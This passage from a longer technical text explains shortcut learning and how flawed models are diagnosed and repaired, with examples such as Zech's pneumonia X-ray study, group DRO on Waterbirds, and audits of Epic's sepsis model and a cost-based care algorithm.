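Shortcuts also arise without anyone planting them. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from these two institutions, but 0.815 on patients from Indiana. The second figure is uncertain because the Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia images, but the gap was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

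A gap like this shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. The patients, the machines or the way doctors labelled the images might have differed. Zech and colleagues noticed that 34% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's, so the source of an image was strong evidence of whether it showed pneumonia. They then trained a network to identify the source, and it was right for more than 99.9% of images from each of the two institutions.

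A model can score well using only the source of each image. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. If one image of each kind is chosen at random, there is a 0.91 × 0.80 = 0.73 probability that the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, and the model ranks these pairs correctly. In about another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same place, and the model is right half the time. Its AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.25 / 2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a model on their test images. When they tested their pneumonia network on each institution separately, where the source could not help, its AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

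They then tested the explanation by drawing new training sets with 10,000 patients from each institution, keeping the overall share of pneumonia at 5%. When both institutions had the same share, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from the two training institutions. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one institution as at the other, the network's score rose on new patients from those two but did not improve in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the difference in pneumonia rates created the shortcut, although the researchers could not rule out other differences between the hospitals.

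Many regions of the image helped to identify its source, including the markers that show the left or right side of the body, so cropping out the markers would probably not have removed the shortcut. Using X-rays from only one hospital system would not have solved the problem either. Zech and colleagues found that a network could also tell which department an X-ray came from, and *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) notes that networks have relied on such irrelevant differences even within one system.

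Researchers built many more such models during the COVID-19 pandemic. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined systems that seemed to detect the disease accurately from chest X-rays but failed at new hospitals. Developers had often taken images of infected and uninfected patients from different collections, so anything that distinguished the collections could serve as a shortcut. According to *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, DeGrave and colleagues found the shortcuts with explanation methods and generative networks. A generative network can learn to redraw an uninfected patient's X-ray so that it resembles an infected patient's. If it keeps altering text at the edge of the image rather than the lungs, the text is a likely shortcut. They warn that doing well at another hospital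 does not prove that a model has learned about the disease, since the same shortcut may work there.

Engineers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they train a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one suspected cue, such as the sharpness of an image. If such a network can separate infected from uninfected patients, the cue is a possible shortcut. These tests found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes broader software that checks a large collection automatically and suggests which images a person should review.

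### Finding the groups that a model gets wrong

Another method starts from the errors. The engineer runs the model on labelled images and converts each image into a list of numbers, usually taken from inside a neural network, so that similar images have similar lists. An algorithm then looks for clusters where the model makes many errors. A person examines each cluster and tries to identify what its images have in common, such as "bicycles seen from behind". This can reveal a problem nobody suspected, because the algorithm does not need a list of possible causes.

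The person's description is only a hypothesis, and some clusters are accidental. Suppose a model gets 10% of images wrong at random, and an engineer divides 4,000 images into 200 groups of 20. On average, about nine groups will contain five or more errors by chance, an error rate of at least 25%. The engineer must therefore collect new images that fit the description and check whether the model fails on those too.

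Nari Johnson and colleagues tested the human part of this process in 2023. They showed 15 people 40 clusters that two such algorithms had found and asked where an object-detection model performed badly. The clusters helped people somewhat more than a naive baseline did, but many still struggled to form a correct hypothesis from a set of pictures. Even a correct hypothesis identifies only where the model fails, not why. If a detector misses bicycles seen from behind, the training data may contain too few of them, or their labels may be wrong, and these faults need different repairs.

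### Whether to use readable models instead

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that developers should use models people can read for high-stakes decisions, rather than use opaque models and then try to explain them. If an explanation matched an opaque model in every case, it could replace the model. Otherwise it is wrong about some cases, and the user may not know which. Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models have to be less accurate, particularly when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure.

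The pneumonia results support her on accuracy, and so does a much larger test by Caruana and colleagues, who used nearly 4,000 features to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The readable model's AUC was 0.7833, and the best opaque model's was 0.7835. In lecture slides, Caruana (2020) quotes a similar finding by Rudin and four co-authors, whose best readable models predicted criminal reoffending about as well as the best opaque ones.

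But readable models do not always perform as well as opaque ones. On another pneumonia dataset from the 1990s, neural networks had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77. Newer readable models might close this gap, but Caruana and colleagues did not report testing theirs on that dataset. Readable models can also be too large for a doctor to check. The model for hospital returns has more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues show the terms that matter most for one patient. This helps a doctor question a particular prediction, but a faulty term could go unnoticed until it affects a patient whose case somebody reviews.

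Images are the hardest case for Rudin's position. The networks in the pneumonia study received X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels, and a curve showing how risk depends on the brightness of one pixel would mean nothing to a radiologist. Rudin and others have therefore designed image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts of training examples. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes another design, which shows how much each patch of an image contributes to the answer. Its maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised the weights, so they pass the test that guided backpropagation failed. But a patch on the lung could contribute because of disease or because of the scanner's contrast, and the patch's location does not show which.

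Accuracy comparisons can also be unfair to readable models. Recognising the hospital greatly raised the X-ray network's AUC, to 0.931. A readable model that could not use this shortcut would have scored lower on the same test even if it detected pneumonia just as well. Correcting the asthma term would probably lower the pneumonia model's held-out score, because the patients with asthma in the test data did survive more often. Rudin's advice is therefore well supported for tables of meaningful features, and developers who prefer an opaque model should have to show that its extra accuracy is real. The evidence for readable models is much weaker for images and sound.

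### Which causes the tools can find

Current tools are most reliable when someone already suspects a cause they can point to, such as a column in a patient's record or a tag on an X-ray. Saliency maps and TCAV are worse at detecting less conspicuous cues, such as a blurred background. Mislabelled examples are even harder to detect with saliency maps, which barely changed when the labels were wrong. Ranking the training examples by influence may work better for finding wrong labels, and Adebayo and colleagues considered it promising in 2020 after initial experiments.

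Finding a likely cause is easier than confirming it. Zech and colleagues could equalise the pneumonia rates, and the gap between hospitals disappeared, as it should have if their diagnosis was right. Caruana and colleagues could not run a comparable test for asthma, because that would have meant withholding intensive care from patients who needed it. They relied on what doctors already knew about how hospitals treat asthma, but had no such knowledge to explain the jump in risk at age 86.

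## Experiments on repairing a trained model

Caruana and colleagues could correct their pneumonia model by changing a single graph. A neural network usually has no separate term for asthma or for the background of a photograph, so an engineer who knows which shortcut the network uses still needs a way to remove it. The main options are to change the training data, change the training objective, retrain only the last layer, or edit weights inside the network.

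Researchers often compare repairs on Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Its images are photographs of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, so a network can do well by recognising the background. Bird and background together define four groups of 3,498, 1,057, 184 and 56 training images, the smallest being waterbirds on land. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues' model classified 97.0% of test images correctly on average, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group it handles worst, was only 63.7%.

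### Changing the data

The obvious repair is to photograph more waterbirds on land, but new data can be hard to collect. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, give the example of photographing cows in a variety of environments.

A cheaper approach is to use the existing images differently. Sagawa and colleagues drew training images from each group equally often, so each image of a waterbird on land appeared about 62 times as often as each image in the largest group. Worst-group accuracy rose to 88.0%, while average accuracy fell to 95.1%. Another approach is to discard images until all groups are the same size. This leaves at most 224 images on Waterbirds, yet *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) quotes a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% for it.

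Equal sampling does not always help. In MultiNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and it can use words such as "never" as a shortcut to answering "contradicts". On this task, equal sampling lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that it overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

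### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training cases, so 56 images out of 4,795 hardly affect the result. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead looks for the network weights θ that achieve

min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; x, y).

Here the sum runs over the n_g training cases in group g, and ℓ is the loss on one case. The quantity to minimise is therefore the highest average loss among the groups.

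The training procedure gives each group a priority q_g, with all priorities adding up to 1. At each step it draws a case from one group, multiplies that group's priority by exp(η × loss), where η is a fixed step size, and rescales all the priorities. It then adjusts the network's weights in proportion to the group's priority. Suppose η is 0.5 and two groups start with priorities of 0.5 and have losses of 2 and 0.1. After one case from each group, the priorities are about 0.72 and 0.28. Equal sampling would keep them at 0.5 however badly the network did on either group.

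This did not work well at first, and worst-group accuracy on new images was 76.9%. The network could memorise every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so even the worst group's training loss was close to zero and training had little left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the network from fitting the training images perfectly, by penalising large weights or stopping training early. They also adjusted the procedure to push training loss lower in small groups, where a network tends to do much worse on new images than on training images. With these changes, worst-group accuracy reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 77.7% on MultiNLI.

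### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues found that an ordinary network has often learned to recognise the birds even though it relies on the background. When they replaced the backgrounds of test images with plain grey, the network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For another network, trained without any birds on the wrong background, worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on normal test images and 94% on images with grey backgrounds.

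The earlier layers of such a network compute features of the bird and of the background, and the last layer combines them into an answer. The fault was mostly in how the last layer weighted the features. The repair is to train the network as usual, then keep the earlier layers fixed and fit a new last layer to a small set of images in which all groups are equally common. Kirichenko and colleagues took these images from the validation data, fitted the layer ten times on different balanced samples, and averaged the resulting weights. With the features already computed, fitting the new layer takes minutes, even with 1.2 million images.

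The table gives accuracy on Waterbirds in per cent. The figures before repair differ because the two teams trained their own networks.

| Repair | Average before | Average after | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing from each group equally often | 97.0 | 95.1 | 63.7 | 88.0 |
| Group DRO | 97.0 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 91.4 |
| Retraining the last layer | 98.1 | 94.2 | 74.9 | 92.9 |

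All three repairs lower average accuracy. Suppose 10,000 new images have the same mix of groups as the training data, so about 117 show waterbirds on land. If this is the worst group, the ordinary network in the group DRO experiment gets about 42 of the 117 wrong, and the repaired network gets at most about 10 wrong. But total errors across the 10,000 images rise from about 300 to about 650. The repair is worthwhile if birds will appear on unusual backgrounds much more often in use than in training, or if errors on those images are especially serious.

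More recent tests suggest that Waterbirds is an easy case. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), a preprint, compared the methods again using one training schedule. On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.2% and group DRO gave 86.3%. On the hardest version of Spawrious, a newer benchmark with misleading backgrounds, retraining the last layer gave only 44.1% and group DRO 40.2%, compared with 34.1% for ordinary training.

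Retraining the last layer also depends on the earlier layers having learned useful features. Alavi trained a network from scratch to distinguish cats from dogs, using images with four artificial shortcuts such as a border and a colour tint. Retraining the whole network on images with altered shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy from zero to 71.3%, but retraining only the last layer raised it to 19.0%. The networks in the Waterbirds experiments, by contrast, had already trained on ImageNet, so they started with features useful for recognising birds. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They concluded that it can improve performance on the worst group but that the network remains susceptible to shortcuts.

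The makeup of the repaired group can also change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of species within the smallest Waterbirds group, and most of the existing repairs it tested lost substantial worst-group accuracy.

### Editing weights inside the network

All these repairs require examples from each group. Santurkar and colleagues instead edited a network using a single altered photograph. They wanted an ImageNet classifier to recognise vehicles on snowy roads, so they pasted snow over the road in a picture of a police van.

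A layer in the network turns one list of numbers, k, into another, v. If the layer is linear, then v = Wk, where W contains the layer's weights. Let k* be the layer's input for the snowy road and v* its output for the same patch of road in the original photograph. The edited weights W′ should satisfy W′k* = v*, so that later layers receive the same numbers for snow as for road. The simplest change that does this is

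W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀk*).

This formula also shows where side effects come from. For any other input k, the output changes by the fraction k*ᵀk / k*ᵀk* of the change made for snow, so an input at right angles to k* is unaffected. Santurkar and colleagues used a more elaborate version, which David Bau and others had developed for networks that generate images. It is designed to change the layer's outputs for the inputs it commonly receives as little as possible.

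The edit reduced errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, whereas further training on the same altered photograph did not. The researchers also checked for side effects on 246 ordinary test images that contained snow, where accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a difference of three images. In a larger automated test, they applied both methods using a few altered images from one class and measured errors in other classes. Editing often reduced those errors by more than 20 percentage points, while further training typically caused more errors than it fixed. The researchers considered only settings that lowered overall accuracy by no more than 0.25%, so the overall loss of accuracy was small partly by design.

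Someone still has to decide which concept to change and whether the change suits every use of the network. Treating snow as road helps the network recognise a van, but Santurkar and colleagues warn that this would be inappropriate if the network also had to recognise things for which snow is an essential clue.

### When there are several shortcuts

Waterbirds has only one planted shortcut. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. Each image shows a car, a background, and an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The network must classify the car as a city type, such as a hatchback, or a country type, such as a truck. In training, the background and the object each match the car's type 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both are misleading in only 0.25% of images, or 10 of the 4,000 in each class.

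The table shows accuracy on images with the training mix, then the drop in percentage points on images with misleading cues. For some repairs, the researchers supplied labels for only one shortcut, as might happen if an engineer had noticed only one.

| Training | Accuracy, training mix | Loss, misleading background | Loss, misleading object | Loss, both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
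| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last layer retrained, background labels | 97.4 | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Group DRO with background labels nearly removed the loss from misleading backgrounds but more than doubled the loss from misleading objects. Li and colleagues describe this increase as the model relying more on the object shortcut.

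Alavi offers a different explanation. Suppose the car contributes 1.5 points towards the right answer, the background 2 and the object 1, and a misleading cue subtracts its points instead. If only the background is misleading, the total is 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5, and the network is right. If an engineer then stops the network from using the object, the total falls to −0.5 and the network is wrong. It relies on the background exactly as much as before, but it has lost a cue that happened to help. If both cues are misleading, the same repair raises the total from −1.5 to −0.5. The repair therefore improves the worst case but breaks a case that used to work. The table fits this pattern, because every repair reduced the loss on images where both cues were misleading.

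Alavi tested the explanation by adding a second shortcut, a watermark, to a version of Waterbirds. Removing only the network's reliance on the background lowered accuracy on images with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing only its reliance on the watermark lowered accuracy on images with only a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Removing either reliance raised worst-group accuracy, and removing both raised it from 66.5% to 98.2%.

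Li and colleagues also found a natural watermark shortcut in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons have Chinese writing across them. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered the accuracy of a standard network from 76.1% to 49.4%. The evidence for a Whac-A-Mole effect is weaker here. Adding the watermark increased the network's accuracy on cartons by 30 points after ordinary training and by 36 after training designed to reduce its reliance on texture. But ImageNet has only 50 test photographs per class, so the six-point difference amounts to three photographs.

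The last row of the table shows a method that Li and colleagues designed to avoid the problem. For each known shortcut, it trains a separate last layer on images in which that cue has been altered. Another layer estimates which kind of alteration a new image most resembles, and the network uses that estimate to combine the last layers' answers. The method worked well for both shortcuts in UrbanCars, but an engineer must know which shortcuts to include.

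Alavi's method, PEEL, swaps suspected cues such as backgrounds, measures how much each swap changes the network's output, and retrains the network on the swapped images. On UrbanCars it raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1%, compared with 80.5% for group DRO. That result used swaps built specifically for the benchmark; with swaps from an image generator, PEEL reached only 72.0%. Faulty swaps lowered accuracy in the Waterbirds experiment with watermarks, where Alavi repaired only the background shortcut. When 5% of the altered images showed the wrong kind of bird for their label, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%, slightly below the unrepaired network's.

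Unknown shortcuts are a harder problem because no method can identify them from the training data without some further assumption, as both Alavi and Li et al. point out. KataGo's developers had a similar difficulty, because training the program against known attacks did not teach it to resist every new one.

### Cases that an update breaks

Even a successful update can make a model get cases wrong that it used to get right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is a case that the old model gets wrong and the new one gets right.

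Suppose an update raises accuracy on 1,000 cases from 90% to 92%.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 30 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 |

The old model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. The new model fixes 50 cases and breaks 30, so it gets 920 right. The negative flip rate is 30 / 1,000, or 3%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also divides this rate by the new model's error rate. Here that gives 3% / 8% = 37.5%, the share of the new model's errors that are on cases the old model got right. The two accuracy figures alone, 90% and 92%, are compatible with anything from 0 to 80 broken cases.

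The fall in average accuracy on Waterbirds gives a minimum negative flip rate for each repair, because negative flips (cases the repair broke) must outnumber positive flips (cases it fixed) by the size of the fall. Compared with the ordinary network, group DRO broke at least 3.5% of cases in data with the training set's mix of groups, and retraining the last layer broke at least 3.9%. The true rates are higher because both methods also fixed many cases.

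Retraining can cause negative flips even when nobody is trying to repair the model. D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50 had nearly equal accuracy but gave different answers for 16% of ordinary photographs. If a developer replaced one copy with another, the new copy would correct about as many answers as it got newly wrong, so up to about 8% of the photographs could be negative flips. The rate would be lower if both copies were wrong on some of the photographs they disagreed about. The larger BiT networks disagreed on 6%, so their limit is about 3%.

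*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains that ordinary training reduces the overall probability of error but does not constrain what the model does on any particular case. An update can also make a model fail on attacker-altered inputs that the old version handled correctly.

A developer can reduce negative flips by adding a penalty during training whenever the new model differs from the old one on a case the old one got right. In the example with 1,000 cases, an update that fixed 30 and broke 10 would also reach 92%, with a third as many negative flips. If the penalty is too strong, however, it can keep the new model from learning to correct the old errors. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) instead uses a validation set to find cases that the model has started to get wrong, and selects new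 training examples accordingly.

### Maintaining learned models and ordinary software

Sculley and colleagues used the maxim "Changing Anything Changes Everything" in *Hidden technical debt in machine learning systems* (2015). The experiments on shortcuts show that a repair can make a model fail on cases it used to get right, even when the weights of other features stay the same, because the model's answer depends on all the weights together.

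There is little evidence about how engineers repair trained models in practice. *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (Zohra and Johnson, 2025) reports preliminary interviews with only four academic researchers, one of whom also had industry experience. They often traced failures to badly formatted input data, and some debugged mainly with print statements and small tests. One interviewee, who had a script that recorded every failure in a table, found that a model was especially poor at identifying names that sounded as if they came from a certain ethnic group, so they found more data with such names and retrained the model. Zohra and Johnson conclude that existing tools often don't give people enough help to find and address the underlying cause of a failure. Four interviews are too few to show how common these practices are, but adding data and retraining is also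 the usual repair in the experiments.

Repairs to ordinary software also break things, which programmers call a regression. They run tests after each change and normally expect all of them to pass. If one fails, they can read the code to find out why. A learned model with 92% accuracy, however, fails 80 tests in 1,000 even when the update is sound, so a developer can easily overlook the 30 new failures among them. Comparing the old and new models' answers case by case will reveal the new failures, provided that somebody has kept the old model and the test includes the relevant cases.

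Rolling back an update is easy for both kinds of system, as long as the developer has saved the previous version. With ordinary software, a programmer can often undo one change and keep the others if they affect separate parts of the code. In the example, going back to the old model restores the 30 cases that the update broke but loses the 50 that it fixed. The developer usually cannot keep the fixes and undo only the damage, because both result from the same changes to the weights. This limitation matters most for systems that are updated frequently, such as Waymo's driverless cars. These experiments did not measure how often programmers' repairs go wrong, so they do not establish that learned models have more regressions than ordinary software.

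## Studies of deployed systems in medicine and other services

In the experiments on repairs, researchers already knew the correct label for every image. When a hospital uses a model, someone has to work out the right answer later, often from records that staff kept for another purpose. In an external validation, people other than the developer compare the model's outputs with what happened to their own patients. In an audit, they look for a particular fault, such as worse results for one group. Both can expose mistakes that the developer's held-out test misses because the training and test data share them, such as a poor definition of the illness.

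Regulators also keep registries of recalls and injuries, but these contain only the failures somebody noticed and reported. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a protocol for a systematic review, lists reasons why device failures go unreported: staff don't realise that a device contributed to the harm, don't know how to report it, or work where reporting is unusual. If software and the doctor both miss a tumour, nobody may link the later diagnosis to the software. Registries also rarely record how often people used a product, so a hundred reports could mean one failure in a thousand uses or one in ten million.

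### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and can alert staff when the score is high. The first version used a weighted sum of features, like the spam filter, but with many more features. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

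In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the hospitalisations with alerts involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case.

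Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply that the model was meant to find patients whom doctors might otherwise miss. The model did so in 183 cases, or 7% of all those with sepsis, by flagging patients who had not received antibiotics promptly. Epic also said that a hospital has to tune the model before using it. Tuning the alert threshold trades missed cases against false alarms, but it cannot change the AUC, which does not depend on any threshold.

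Part of the gap between the two sets of figures came from differing definitions of sepsis. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but identified sepsis from billing codes, which are too imprecise to be useful to doctors. Hospitals write bills after treatment, so the codes are also a poor guide to when the sepsis began. A later study by Cull and colleagues also used diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, although it took place at a different hospital.

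Another explanation is that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. Kamran and colleagues tested this in 2024 by keeping only the predictions the model made before treatment began. The model's AUC then fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, according to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. This is good evidence that much of the model's apparent skill came from the doctors' own suspicions.

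The model's performance also varied by hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside validations of the first version, so a hospital could not have inferred its own AUC from Epic's figure.

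### Whether the second version fixed the fault

In 2022 Epic released a very different second version, which uses many small decision trees instead of a weighted sum. Epic trained it to predict sepsis under the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, which is based on organ failure around the time of a suspected infection. Hospitals can adjust it with data from their own past patients before using it.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had all made this adjustment. The old version, which ran in the background for comparison, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version was better at every site. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the independent results this time.

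| Health system | AUC, new version | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of alerts that were right | Sepsis cases with no usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

A hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would catch far fewer than 60% of sepsis cases if its patients resembled Michigan's. The last column shows the cases the researchers left out because the patient met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. The model needs a blood count to give a reliable score that early. If it catches 60% of the remaining cases at Michigan, it catches only about 42% of all cases there.

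False alarms are still common, mainly because sepsis is rare. Once those early cases are excluded, about 410 of every 10,000 visits at Michigan involved sepsis, and the model flagged 246 of them. It also flagged 17% of the other 9,590, or about 1,630 false alerts. These figures count a case as caught if the score crossed the threshold at any time before the sepsis began. To find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff at the four systems would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts.

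The alerts could have made the model look more accurate in the test than it was, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order blood cultures and antibiotics, and researchers identify Sepsis-3 partly by those orders. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests that any such effect was small. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States, because nobody treating patients there saw the scores. Over 198,494 visits, the AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for a definition based on US hospital quality reporting, and 0.85 for one that public health officials use to track sepsis. They also cite a 2025 evaluation by Currey and Tarabichi in an emergency department, which found an AUC of 0.90 for the new version and 0.77 for the old.

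The new version depends less on doctors' suspicions. For Sepsis-3, Dutta and colleagues found no loss of accuracy when they kept only the predictions made before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. But the AUC fell to 0.75 for predictions made before doctors first ordered lactate, a blood test they often use when they suspect sepsis. No more than half the alerts were right at any threshold.

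The revision therefore fixed much of the fault in ranking patients and reduced the burden of false alerts, but did not remove it. Epic replaced the model instead of repairing it, and changed the algorithm, the definition of sepsis and the training data together, so these results do not show which change helped most. Wong and colleagues could not say how the new version performs without local adjustment, and they did not test whether it saves lives. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

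### A model that predicted cost instead of illness

US health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one such product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. According to slides about the study in SCAN Health Plan's *dissecting algorithmic bias*, health systems applied the software to 70 million patients a year.

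The researchers had the scores and medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically considered patients for its programme if their scores were in the top 3%. The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The scores therefore understated how much help Black patients needed.

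The cause was the developers' choice to predict future healthcare costs, which the software did accurately. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on an equally ill white patient, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. As with the pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective, the data reflected the care that patients had received as well as their illness. A held-out test would not have revealed the problem, because it would have compared predicted costs with actual costs.

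Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same records. Black patients made up 14% of the top 3% of patients when the target was total cost, 21% when it was avoidable costs, such as those of emergency visits, and 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Separately from these models, the researchers calculated the effect of an ideal selection, in which the hospital replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the disparity disappeared. The share of Black patients among those who qualified for help would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%.

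The company that made the software repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the company and the researchers changed the target to a combination of cost and health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

This is one of the clearest cases of successful diagnosis and correction, because the researchers could name the cause, predict whom it would harm, and greatly reduce the measured bias by changing it. They had two advantages that many engineers lack. They could find the fault without looking inside the model, because it lay in a choice a person had made, and the records already contained a better measure of need. But the 84% reduction was calculated from past records and does not show how many more patients received help afterwards.

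### What device recalls record

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of medical devices that use AI, and a separate database of recalls. A recall can mean removing a device or correcting one that stays in use. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched the two sources in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the 950 devices, or 6.3%, in 182 recall events. Of those events, 43% came within a year of the FDA clearing the device, about twice the rate for all devices cleared through the same route, known as 510(k). Under 510(k), a company can get clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, without a prospective test on patients.

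Lee and colleagues sorted the recalls by the causes manufacturers gave. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109, delays or loss of function for 44, and physical or biochemical hazards for 27. They found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjusting for type of manufacturer, year of clearance and medical specialty.

A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between a lack of clinical evidence and recalls. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices it examined, typically about 15 months after authorisation. They recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other characteristics, the estimated risk of recall for devices with missing information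 about clinical studies was 1.39 times as high, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect.

Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of those that were software alone. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference. A scanner with an AI feature may reach the market without a clinical study and later be recalled for a mechanical fault. Such cases would link missing validation with recalls even if the learned model worked perfectly.

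None of these studies reports what share of recalls concerned the learned part of a device. The reasons listed for 113 recalls of 40 devices in Lin, Jain and colleagues' *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) suggest that many did not. They include a cracked probe handle, lubricating grease that left marks on head scans, and software that could bring up the wrong patient when a doctor compared scans. One device had low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis, which could be a fault in a learned model, but the entry does not give the cause.

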